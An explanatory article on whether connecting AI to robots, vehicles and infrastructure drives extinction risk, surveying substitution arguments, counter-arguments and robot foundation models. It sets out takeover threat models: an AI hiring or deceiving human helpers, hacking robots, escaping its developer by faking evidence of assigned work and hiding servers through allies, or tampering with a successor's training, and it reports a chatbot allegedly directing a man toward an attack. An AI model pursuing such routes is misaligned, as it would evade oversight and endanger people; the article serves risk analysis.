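# AI control of physical machines as a source of extinction risk

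## What it means to connect AI to machines, and how to measure the risk that adds

AI controls physical machines when it operates robots, vehicles, weapons, factories or infrastructure without a person carrying out each action. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much this adds to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Some think an AI system could kill everyone only if people connected it to such machines. Others think a capable enough system would get physical work done anyway, by hiring or deceiving people, ordering from laboratories and hacking into equipment, so connecting it directly adds little risk.

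The journalist Timothy B. Lee named the two camps in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). "Singularists" expect a superintelligent AI to gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. "Physicalists", including Lee, would rather keep people in charge of power plants, factories and military hardware, because they think a rogue AI would start out with none of these.

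### From advice to movement

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve, a robot arm or a weapon release. Direct control means that an AI system commands actuators without a person carrying out the action. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, make the same distinction in their definition of "physical AI", which requires at least one actuator and some autonomy and excludes AI that acts through human intermediaries. Indirect action, which is somewhat broader than what they exclude, means that an AI causes physical effects by paying, persuading or deceiving people, ordering services, or breaking into machines that nobody gave it control of.

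Real systems lie on a scale from less to more direct control of machines. At the low end, a chatbot only gives advice. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, recounts a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini allegedly gave a man the address of a real storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an "accident" that would eliminate a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. Gemini had no way to carry out the plan without him.

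A digital agent is further along because it takes actions on computers itself. It can answer email or keep a calendar, and with a funded account it could place an order for a warehouse or laboratory to carry out. An agent that can hack could affect more physical equipment. In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia got into computers that ran part of Ukraine's power grid and cut off power to about 200,000 people. Utility workers restored it a few hours later by bypassing the computers. The hackers were human, but the same commands from an AI would have had the same effect. Such a grid is a cyber-physical system, meaning physical equipment run by networked computers. RAND, the American research organisation, applies the term to robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power.

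Hacking counts as indirect action because no one chose to connect the AI to the machines, and a decision to keep AI away from the grid's controls would not by itself have kept out an intruder. The case is awkward because an AI that had hacked in would be moving switches and valves with nobody in between, as it would under direct control.

In the most direct kind of connection, a model drives a robot. In one experiment cited by the Physical AI Safety Institute, Anthropic's model Claude steered a robot and, when a user asked, photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave the user the images. Developers are now building robot foundation models, large general-purpose models that take plain-language instructions and output movements. These outputs go to the motors without anyone having to agree to carry them out.

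### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

Extinction means the death of every human being, a far higher bar than catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who led a study of whether AI could cause extinction, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four outcomes that public debate tends to run together: mass mortality, the destruction of technological civilisation, biological extinction and permanent loss of human control. The collapse of the world economy would not necessarily end civilisation, and people could survive even if civilisation did end. As long as anyone is alive, humanity is not extinct, even if the survivors' chances are poor.

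Disempowerment is a separate outcome, in which people permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places extinction at the extreme end of a scale, under "strict" loss of control, where the harm is permanent and nobody can contain it. It uses "bounded" for forms that people could in principle reverse. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and very speculative, argues that an AI takeover would probably kill large fractions of humanity but that literal extinction is unlikely. Quoted probabilities of "doom" can blur these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use the word to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

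The distinction matters especially for writing about robots, much of which concerns lesser harms. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked drones and ground vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while driverless vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. The attack would put about a million people at direct risk and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. That would be a national disaster, but it would directly threaten only about one in eight thousand people alive today. *open questions in physical ai safety*, a 2026 survey of the field's unsolved problems, warns that a fleet running one model can fail everywhere in the same way at once, whereas a single failure is usually local. The survey expressly does not claim that a humanoid robot will end the world.

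Either a misaligned AI or deliberate misuse could cause any of these outcomes. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that people find it hard to specify what they want, that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and that a capable system may therefore resist correction. In deliberate misuse, a person who wants to cause harm gets an AI to help, for instance with a biological weapon. Machines matter more to a misaligned AI, which starts with no body of its own and, if its goals lie in the future, has to outlast the people who keep it running. A malicious person can already act physically and may not care whether any computer outlasts the victims.

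### Three jobs for machines

Machines could play three separate roles in human extinction. They could give an AI access to the physical world, kill people, and keep the AI running afterwards.

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that access to robots could let an AI do physical work for which it now needs people. An AI trying to use a bomb or a biological weapon must today persuade people to do key parts of the task, whereas a dexterous robot could gather the components, assemble the weapon and put it in place. The institute grants that it would currently be easier for frontier AI to get people to act than to do the same thing with a robot, so its argument depends on that changing.

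Armed drones could do some of the killing in an extinction caused by AI, but a pathogen kills without any machinery once it is spreading. Vermeer's team looked at nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and changes to the climate, none of which depends on robots to strike each victim. The difficulty the team found with pathogens was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to infect or kill them by some other means.

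Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people currently supply. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would have to be able to maintain themselves and multiply without people before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". Cotra does not apply this requirement to takeover, because AI systems might firmly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. A shortage of capable robots could therefore be an obstacle to extinction without preventing disempowerment.

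Vermeer's study lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and they match these jobs fairly well: an objective that led it to do so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. In this list, persuasion is a way to gain access without robots. The team judged that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

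Separating these jobs shows that some well-known disagreements are partly about different things. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued in 2023 that AI "cannot physically hunt us", and that it depends on people for mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity. These points concern killing and upkeep. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, and exploit unknown software flaws to get into military networks that nobody had opened to it. Nearly all of that concerns access. Both could be right, since an AI might be able to break into every networked machine on Earth and still find none that could repair a fallen power line. Swoboda and colleagues add that such a system would probably acquire resources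 without human help, but the means they describe, trading and persuasion, both work through an economy full of living people.

Other disagreements remain after the sorting because both sides are discussing the same job. Lee doubts that an AI could recruit conspirators who would work for months or years and keep the secret from their families, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Lee is answering, credits a superintelligence with a "social manipulation superpower". In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee both discuss upkeep but differ by decades over when machines could take it on.

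### Two meanings of "major driver"

People who call connected machines a major driver of extinction risk may mean that such machines appear in most of the ways extinction could happen, or that withholding the machines would block most of those ways. One of these claims can be true while the other is false.

The number of extinctions that involve connected machines can be much larger than the number that depend on them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 possible futures end in extinction through AI. In 2 of them, the AI succeeds only through machines that people had connected to it. In 5, it has both connected machines and another route that would have been enough, such as hired laboratories or hacked equipment. In the remaining 3, it uses no connected machines. Connected machines are therefore involved in 7 of the 10 extinctions, but never connecting any would have prevented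 only 2, because in the other 5 the AI would have used its other route.

Much depends on the word "enough". Suppose that in those 5 futures the other route is less than certain, and let *q* be the chance that it succeeds when the connected machines are missing. The expected number of extinctions prevented by never connecting is then

2 + 5 × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 1, the answer is 2, as before. If *q* is one half, the answer is 4.5, and if *q* is 0, it is 7, the same as the number of futures in which the machines appear. Much of the disagreement over connecting AI to machines is about *q*, meaning how well an AI could manage without that connection, through people, laboratories and break-ins.

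Now suppose that every one of the 10 futures needs robots at some later stage, to reach the last survivors or to keep the power on. That includes the 3 in which people had connected nothing. There the AI might gain power through people and software, and afterwards seize robots that nobody had given it or have new ones built. With *q* back at 1, the count looks like this:

| Invented futures ending in extinction | Number | Prevented by "do not connect" | Prevented by "do not build" |
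|---|---|---|---|
| Only through machines people had connected | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Connected machines, and another sufficient route | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No connected machines | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A rule against connecting AI to robots still leaves robots that an AI might take over by hacking or bribery. A rule against making capable robots would leave none to seize, but the 10 in the last column depends on conditions that may not hold. The rule would have to bind everyone, including any people the AI paid to break it, and it would have to last, since an AI already in power could wait and have the robots made later. It would also prevent only the extinctions, because an AI without robots might still rule over people and keep them working. The supposition itself may also be wrong, because a system indifferent to its own survival needs no upkeep, and Cotra thinks small self-replicating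 machines, partly biological, might do the work of robots.

Accounts of Vermeer's study are also ambiguous about how an AI would get control. Vermeer writes that an AI would have to "gain control" of key physical systems, which it might do by theft. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes the danger from an AI "given enough access to critical systems". If an AI needs control of those systems, however it gets it, then securing them against intruders matters as much as not handing them over.

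### Four views

Some people think direct control adds little risk, because any AI able to kill everyone could reach the physical world through people and hacked systems. They would put *q* close to 1 in the invented example, and Swoboda and colleagues argue along these lines. Others, represented by the Physical AI Safety Institute, put *q* lower because they think an AI's need for human hands is a real check today, and that capable robots would remove it. A third group sees the main danger in the automation of the physical economy, and is concerned less with who connected which robot than with whether machines can mine, build and repair without people. A fourth group focuses on the means of killing, and worries most about autonomous weapons and about nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which states order and launch nuclear weapons. Although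 Lee has doubts about today's robots, he counts military drones that go rogue or are hacked among the most plausible existential risks from AI.

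## The case that direct control of machines adds little risk

People who think direct control adds little risk argue that an AI with no machines of its own would find substitutes for them. Their argument has four steps.

1. The scarce input is the ability to plan. Whoever plans well enough can obtain money, tools and helpers.
2. A capable AI can therefore buy, persuade, deceive or hack its way to physical effects.
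3. Withholding actuators removes only one route among many.
4. Safety work therefore belongs on the AI's goals and abilities, rather than on the machines people connect to it.

The argument depends most on its second step, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, an AI without machines has some way of affecting the physical world. Hardly anyone disputes that, since a chatbot that talks one person into running an errand is enough to establish it. On the strong reading, the AI's other ways of affecting the world would work about as well as machines people had handed over to it, even for a plan as demanding as killing everyone. The fourth step depends on the strong reading, which puts *q* close to 1 in the invented example of ten futures.

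### Acting without a body

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a machine far more intelligent than people that prepares in secret and acts openly only once it no longer needs to hide. To get things done outside computers during the secret period, it could hack into robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or make money online and buy services. Bostrom grants that the system must eventually gain access to an actuator. But he thinks one compliant accomplice would probably be enough during the secret period, after which the system could build machines of its own.

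Bostrom also asks whether the spread of drones, automated laboratories and automated factories would help a superintelligence, and doubts that it would matter in the end. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he writes. He doubts that it matters whether people connect the AI to machines, but machines still play a large part in the outcome he describes, because the AI builds its own infrastructure of physical manipulators.

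Bostrom uses a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, to show how little human help an AI might need. An AI learns to design proteins that assemble into tiny machines, emails an order to commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone into mixing what arrives. The first crude machines then build better ones. Bostrom thinks only the molecular design requires superhuman ability, because con artists already persuade strangers to follow instructions every day. But the scenario depends on a technology that nobody has built, and if the design fails, the person's help is useless. Bostrom offers it as an illustration and warns readers not to focus on the details.

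Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses the threat from an AI "stuck inside a computer". A short reply on the website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, argues that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking its users. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. They also note that many users demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to recruit anyone.

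The comparison with prison is weaker than the one with GPT-4o. A jailed crime boss usually built an organisation before going to prison, and his lieutenants know that people who disobey are punished. An AI would have to start without one, though it could approach a great many people at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever AI could also get robots by hacking them or deceiving the people in charge. They suggest that a superintelligence might not even need robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They present this as plausible rather than certain, and in their short reply they do not specify what the assistants would make.

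Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a milder position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and considers whether it could take over the world. He calls its lack of a body the "best possible counterargument", but answers that the AI could seize existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, build a fleet of robots, or pay and manipulate people. He adds that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. Much of this answer relies on machines, so it supports the claim that an AI could get robots more than the claim that it could do without them.

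The argument also appears in writing on harms short of extinction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires a worker through an online labour platform gains the worker's physical abilities.

### Several hundred million ordinary workers

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Amodei all have in mind systems much smarter than any person. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, dropped that assumption in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but is not fundamentally more capable. The danger in his scenario comes from the number of copies. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just trained one could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

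Karnofsky adapts his estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computing human-level AI will need. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and that one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> of them per second. The training budget would therefore pay for

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time.

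A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for one year. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 percent of it. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

The result depends entirely on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that input to the central estimate would cut the workforce to 30 million. He notes that using all of the report's central assumptions gives a larger workforce than his, because they also include more computing for training. Amodei uses projected computer clusters to estimate millions of copies, each working at 10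 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at the top of that range would do as much thinking as 100 million people. In both estimates, the workforce is the size of a large country's.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine many skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation "just by using the Internet". An appendix to the essay tries to answer the objection that people could switch off the servers. The AIs might recruit human allies who would rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs a headquarters that looked like an ordinary business. They might find security holes in their developer's systems and fake the evidence that they were doing their assigned work. They might strike a deal with a government. From a safe base they could earn money, design weapons, break into other people's equipment, and get robots manufactured with hidden access built in.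 Karnofsky presents all of these as speculative examples.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his essay is about takeover and would cover extinction only if the AIs went on to kill everyone. The AIs' headquarters in his scenario also builds factories and robots. As in Bostrom's account, the AI starts without machines but later acquires many. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the need for machines explicit in its title.

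### What withholding robots would take away

Some people who do not accept the whole argument still support its third step, that a robot body is one route among many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, answers the objection that "AI has no body" by treating embodiment as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. The paper concludes that a body widens what an AI can do, but that an AI can have serious effects without one.

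The paper cites two earlier experiments on language models as evidence. ReAct had models alternate between reasoning and taking actions in test environments, and Toolformer trained a model to call other software and use the answers. The paper cautions that these experiments show only that text can lead to actions under tested conditions, which is far short of running critical infrastructure reliably.

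The paper also sets out what an AI's practical power depends on:

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* stands for cognitive abilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority people have delegated to the system, *k* for coordination with other systems and organisations, and *η* for the surroundings, including institutions and safeguards. The paper leaves *F* unspecified, so nobody can use the expression to calculate how much power an AI loses when it has no robots, but it is useful for stating the dispute. The substitution argument is a claim about the shape of *F*: once *c* is large enough, the AI can obtain resources it was not given and act without delegated authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not go that far, arguing that intelligence alone is not enough and that limits on access can reduce particular risks if people keep enforcing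 them.

In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom describes denying an AI the internet or robotic arms as a way to control its capabilities. He thinks this could help in the early stages of building a superintelligence, but expects the machine would soon find a way to trick the people guarding it.

People can accept this argument and still expect AI to be connected to machines. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies and governments will put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy, possibly including direct control of many robots and weapons. He thinks the danger would exist even without that control. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI companies will hand over fleets of robots to AI "while congratulating themselves on their boldness".

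### Human ability, or far above it

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over, including hacking, social manipulation and strategy. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This makes the second step almost true by definition, because a system that is better at persuading than everybody else combined will find someone to carry out physical tasks for it. It remains uncertain whether greater intelligence would bring abilities like that.

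The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily bring a machine great power. Bostrom argues that humans gained great power from a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, bigger but not in charge. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion added that people 20,000 years ago had hardly any of today's capabilities, and attributed the difference to accumulated culture and technology. Another answered that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. An AI trained on humanity's writings would start with much of the accumulated knowledge, but without the equipment that people built using it.

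Karnofsky's version avoids the dispute over superpowers, but it requires many copies that work together against people and escape their developer's control without losing the computers they run on. He assumes that the copies would coordinate. A few escaped copies with human-level skills would resemble a competent criminal gang that can work without sleep. They could steal, hire people and break into networks, but human gangs can do all that and also have bodies, and none has come close to killing everyone. Copies with only human-level skills would therefore need large numbers to make up for the missing superpowers.

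A system of roughly human ability might have one way around this. If it worked inside an AI company, it could try to tamper with the training of the next model and leave the physical problem to that more capable successor. The successor would still need a physical means of acting, so the case would again depend on an AI far above human ability.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments depend heavily on AI being able to take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try faces much more complicated trade-offs. Withholding robots makes no difference if an AI has many other paths that are all nearly sure to work. But if its best plan has even odds and failure would lead people to shut it down, losing access to robots could lower the odds and might also deter it from trying. The ten-futures example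 leaves out this deterrent effect because it counts only futures in which an AI has already tried and succeeded.

History offers some support for the idea that modest advantages can be enough to win. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) cites Hernán Cortés, whose small expedition defeated the far more numerous Aztec Empire through timing, terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Those allies supplied much of the force, but they were helping with a conquest and expected to live in the world that followed. An AI that wanted everyone dead would need its helpers to work towards their own deaths, so it would probably have to hide its aim from them.

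### Speed, reliability and secrecy

A route to human extinction that doesn't rely on connected machines could still be slower, less likely to work or easier to notice than one that does. Even Bostrom concedes that a takeover through politics, financial markets or hacked weapons might be needlessly slow compared with one in which the AI builds its own machinery and no longer depends on human minds and bodies.

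*The Industrial Explosion* describes how AI might direct human labour, tracking many workers in real time and adjusting the plan as they go. It expects this to come before fully automated robot factories, because directing people requires advances only in thinking. That favours the substitution argument, at least early on. But *The Industrial Explosion* also expects human efficiency to limit AI-directed labour, so that further growth would require robots. This is a problem for the first step of the argument. Planning ability is scarce today, but the 300 million tireless planners in Karnofsky's scenario would make it plentiful, leaving physical labour, materials and time on laboratory equipment in short supply.

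Physical experiments are a likely bottleneck. In an exchange at Understanding AI, one participant supposed that an AI with goals could get money and pay or persuade people "to be its hands as needed". The other stressed the "perspiration" of science, meaning physical experiments, and gave the example of a million fast-thinking AIs designing a rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, arguing that an AI could run many complicated tests at once and accept tangled results, because a fast thinker could easily untangle them. It could also build tools to speed up later experiments, such as a single engineered bacterium that produced all the drugs it wanted to try. These methods would reduce the number of rounds of experiments, but the first round would still go only as fast as the laboratory running it.

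A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing Karnofsky's essay alongside pieces by Cotra and Yudkowsky, objects that takeover scenarios leave out such practical matters. Researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many academic articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, without any clear acceleration in science. New weapons also require precision factories, particular materials and long testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the critic does not believe that people hired online could build a factory for molecular machines in a few months. The critic also doubts that an AI could recruit followers. Napoleon won loyalty partly by his presence, which an AI on a screen would lack. A human front man would have power over the AI that relied on him, and governments could freeze the money it used for bribes.

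One commenter accepted that people would need many years to build such a factory, but argued that a superintelligence could replace much of the experimentation with thought, and would need to do so for only one decisive technology. The commenter compared it to speedrunners, who finish video games far faster than good players do, even without exploiting bugs. On loyalty, the commenter argued that many rulers in history held power from behind the throne, and that an AI trained on the internet and on conversations with millions of people would have had plenty of practice. The commenter expected swarms of tiny machines between one day and five years after human-level AI, and guessed that the critic might say three to ten years.

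The two ranges overlap, so the disagreement is largely about time. People would have many chances to notice the purchases, building work and failed tests over five years, but almost none in one day. The critic's doubts about loyalty look weaker now that users have campaigned to save a chatbot. The doubts about factories have held up better. Speedrunners are not good evidence against the doubts about factories, because they get their times by playing the same game repeatedly, which is a form of experiment.

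A plan's reliability depends a good deal on how many people it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 95 percent chance of doing the job and telling nobody, and that one failure ruins the plan. With *n* independent helpers, the plan survives with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Helpers needed | Chance that none of them fails or talks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

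This is why Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "a couple of assistants" matters so much. People are a fairly good substitute for machines when an AI needs only two helpers, but a poor one when it needs a hundred. The AI could improve its chances by hiring spares, or by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces so that the helpers had no secret to tell. It could also try again after a failure, unless the failure had alerted people. Robots break down and leave records too, so human helpers should be compared with a robot fleet whose own chance of working unnoticed may be well below 100%.

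Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would choose a specific technology and state their assumptions about the AI, including how many copies run, how fast they think and which actuators they have. They would then estimate how long development would take. Doing this twice for the same weapon, once with robots and once with only hired people, would let them estimate how much time direct control saves. That estimate would be much more relevant to the dispute than another list of possible routes.

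### From routes to priorities

The fourth step is a recommendation to work on AI's goals. After addressing AI's lack of a physical body, Amodei turns to what he calls the key question, which is whether AI models would choose to take over and under what conditions. The recommendation is appealing because an AI that never tries to harm people is safe whether it controls robots, laboratories or bank accounts. If work on its goals succeeds, it protects against every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of.

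However, the recommendation does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Developers may fail to give an AI the right goals, or may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. In either case, people would also want barriers, and the argument that blocking one route leaves others open applies equally to each barrier. Screening laboratory orders would not prevent hacking, for example, and better network security would not prevent bribery. Anyone who accepted this argument every time would build no barriers, even if several together would stop most attempts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that blocking an essential stage can lower the risk of one pathway, but that people must examine the alternatives before drawing conclusions about the total risk.

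Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find whichever gap people had left. A ban on robots would do little to stop a system that capable. But the human-level copies that Karnofsky describes have to recruit allies, hide their servers and wait for factories to deliver, so each route that people close would delay them and give people another chance to notice.

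## The case that robots remove a check that human hands provide

An AI that has to recruit people can fail because one of them refuses, gives up or calls the police. Some researchers regard this need as a protection and expect capable robots to remove it. The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) contains an early version of the idea. It accepts that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but says this depends largely on people "deciding to give it executive control".

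The Physical AI Safety Institute gave a fuller argument in its 2026 white paper, which focuses on robot foundation models. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed motion, so it could replace a human accomplice only in a task it already performs. A robot that followed any plain-language instruction could replace an accomplice in many tasks.

### How a robot foundation model works

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models. Each starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train it to produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the approach to RT-2, the first model of this kind.

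At each step the model receives camera images *I*, an instruction *ℓ* and the robot's own state *s*, such as the angles of its joints. It returns a "chunk", a short sequence of movement commands. In symbols, the model is a rule π that gives a probability to each possible chunk:

π(*a*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t+1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t+H−1</sub> | *I*<sub>t</sub>, *ℓ*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>)

Each *a* is one command, and *H* is the number of commands in the chunk. Chunks let a model control a robot that needs commands more often than the model can run. If the model finishes two calculations a second and the robot needs 50 commands a second, each chunk must hold at least 25 commands.

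A language model writes by choosing from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, one popular way to adapt a model to control a robot is to reassign its least-used tokens to movements. About seven numbers describe a robot arm's movement: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Dividing the range of each number into, for example, 256 steps turns a movement into seven tokens. People then operate a robot by remote control through many tasks, and developers train the model on the recordings to produce the tokens that match what the operators did.

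Many newer models add a second network, an "action expert", that generates smooth movements directly as numbers. One example is π0.7, from the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence, which has four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in its language model and 860 million in its action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Other developers use one model to plan and a separate one to move. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) note in *Butter-Bench* that robotics companies choose planners much smaller than the best language models, partly because small models respond faster. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, used a planner with seven billion parameters.

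Robots have far less training data than chatbots. Kadam and Parsa report that π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, trained on about 10,000 hours of data from remotely operated robots. Developers now add simulations, the robots' own attempts and video of people at work. When researchers tested what each kind of data contributed to the later π0.5, text and pictures from the web helped the robot with objects missing from its robot data, but had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Data from other robots and other places mattered more in homes the robot had never seen. A model trained on a lot of web data can therefore still perform physical tasks poorly.

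### What current robots can do

According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, robot foundation models in published research typically complete 80 to 90 percent of tasks in controlled benchmarks. The institute expects more failures in ordinary use. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

Such failure rates compound over a long job. A robot that must complete ten tasks in a row, with a 90 percent chance of success at each and no second try, finishes the job about 35 percent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). At 80 percent per task the figure is 11 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. Real jobs may go better, because a robot that notices it has dropped a cup can pick it up and continue, but mistakes with explosives or germs would be harder to correct.

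Robots are improving quickly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that performs many dexterous tasks as well as models trained specially for them. With the model, a new type of robot could also fold laundry, even though the training data had no examples of that robot doing so. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that trains robots on their own attempts and on experts' corrections. On the hardest tasks in a set that included folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failures. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models at its customers' sites says that success rates have risen with each generation, though a team of people still steps in remotely. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls its most capable vision-language-action model.

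Newer results weaken the white paper's claim that language models control robots poorly without robot training. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) shows Google's general-purpose model using a simple robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it, without training for the task. The model had ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place", so it did not have to work out every joint movement. It also controlled a four-legged Spot robot, practising in a simulation before using the robot to step on a real bin's pedal and drop in a can. These demonstrations suggest that the same AI that makes a plan could soon carry out some of it without a specialised robot model, though they do not establish how often Gemini would fail.

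Robots have advanced further in walking and running than in working with their hands. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than two and a half hours. The 2026 winner had its own lane, a mapped route and a human support crew.

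RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer and colleagues) reports that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. Most of these could not assemble anything. General-purpose home robots are only beginning to appear, and at least two companies have promised deliveries in 2026.

### Replacing the willing person

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues mainly that an AI would not have to persuade a dexterous robot to help it, as it would a human accomplice. Companies will have strong economic reasons to put such robots in homes, warehouses and industry, where some would work beside sensitive infrastructure. An AI with harmful goals, whether its own or a criminal's, would then have robots already in place to carry them out.

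The institute concedes that people are easier to use than robots for now, so its argument is a forecast. The forecast depends on a cycle that many investors have bet on, in which working robots collect data, the data improves the models, and better models sell more robots. Companies developing robot foundation models and humanoids had raised more than $18.7 billion by mid-2026. Investors have been wrong about robots before, and the institute asks only that people take seriously the chance that investors are right this time.

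Bostrom and Amodei expect a sufficiently capable AI to obtain or build robots whatever people do. The institute also forecasts that robots with good hands could arrive before AI can advance robotics research on its own. If so, an AI could for a time use robots that people had built but could not have invented them, and withholding robots during that period would deny it machines it could not develop itself. If AI learns to do robotics research first, that period may never come. The demonstrations with Gemini 4 Argon make the institute's order of events less certain, since Rao also describes the model improving a robot's actions through simulation and repeated trials on hardware. Alt and colleagues, who founded Convergent Robotics, doubt that a superintelligent language model would simply "solve" robotics. They argue that physical work requires many different skills, which AI will acquire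 gradually as people deploy it, so people will have time to choose what kinds of robots they want.

How much protection comes from an AI needing human help depends on the task. A person who knows the purpose of a job can refuse it, but a courier who delivers a sealed box has no reason to. Robots would therefore help an AI more with plans whose purpose is obvious to anyone taking part, such as carrying a bomb into a crowd or shooting prisoners, than with plans it could divide into ordinary errands. The alleged Gemini case is poor evidence for this protection, because the man gave up only when no truck arrived. A robot might have waited longer, but it would have had no truck to attack either. The institute notes that the model's alleged behaviour followed a long conversation with the man. It knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals without a long conversation first,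 though it adds that home robots will have long conversations too.

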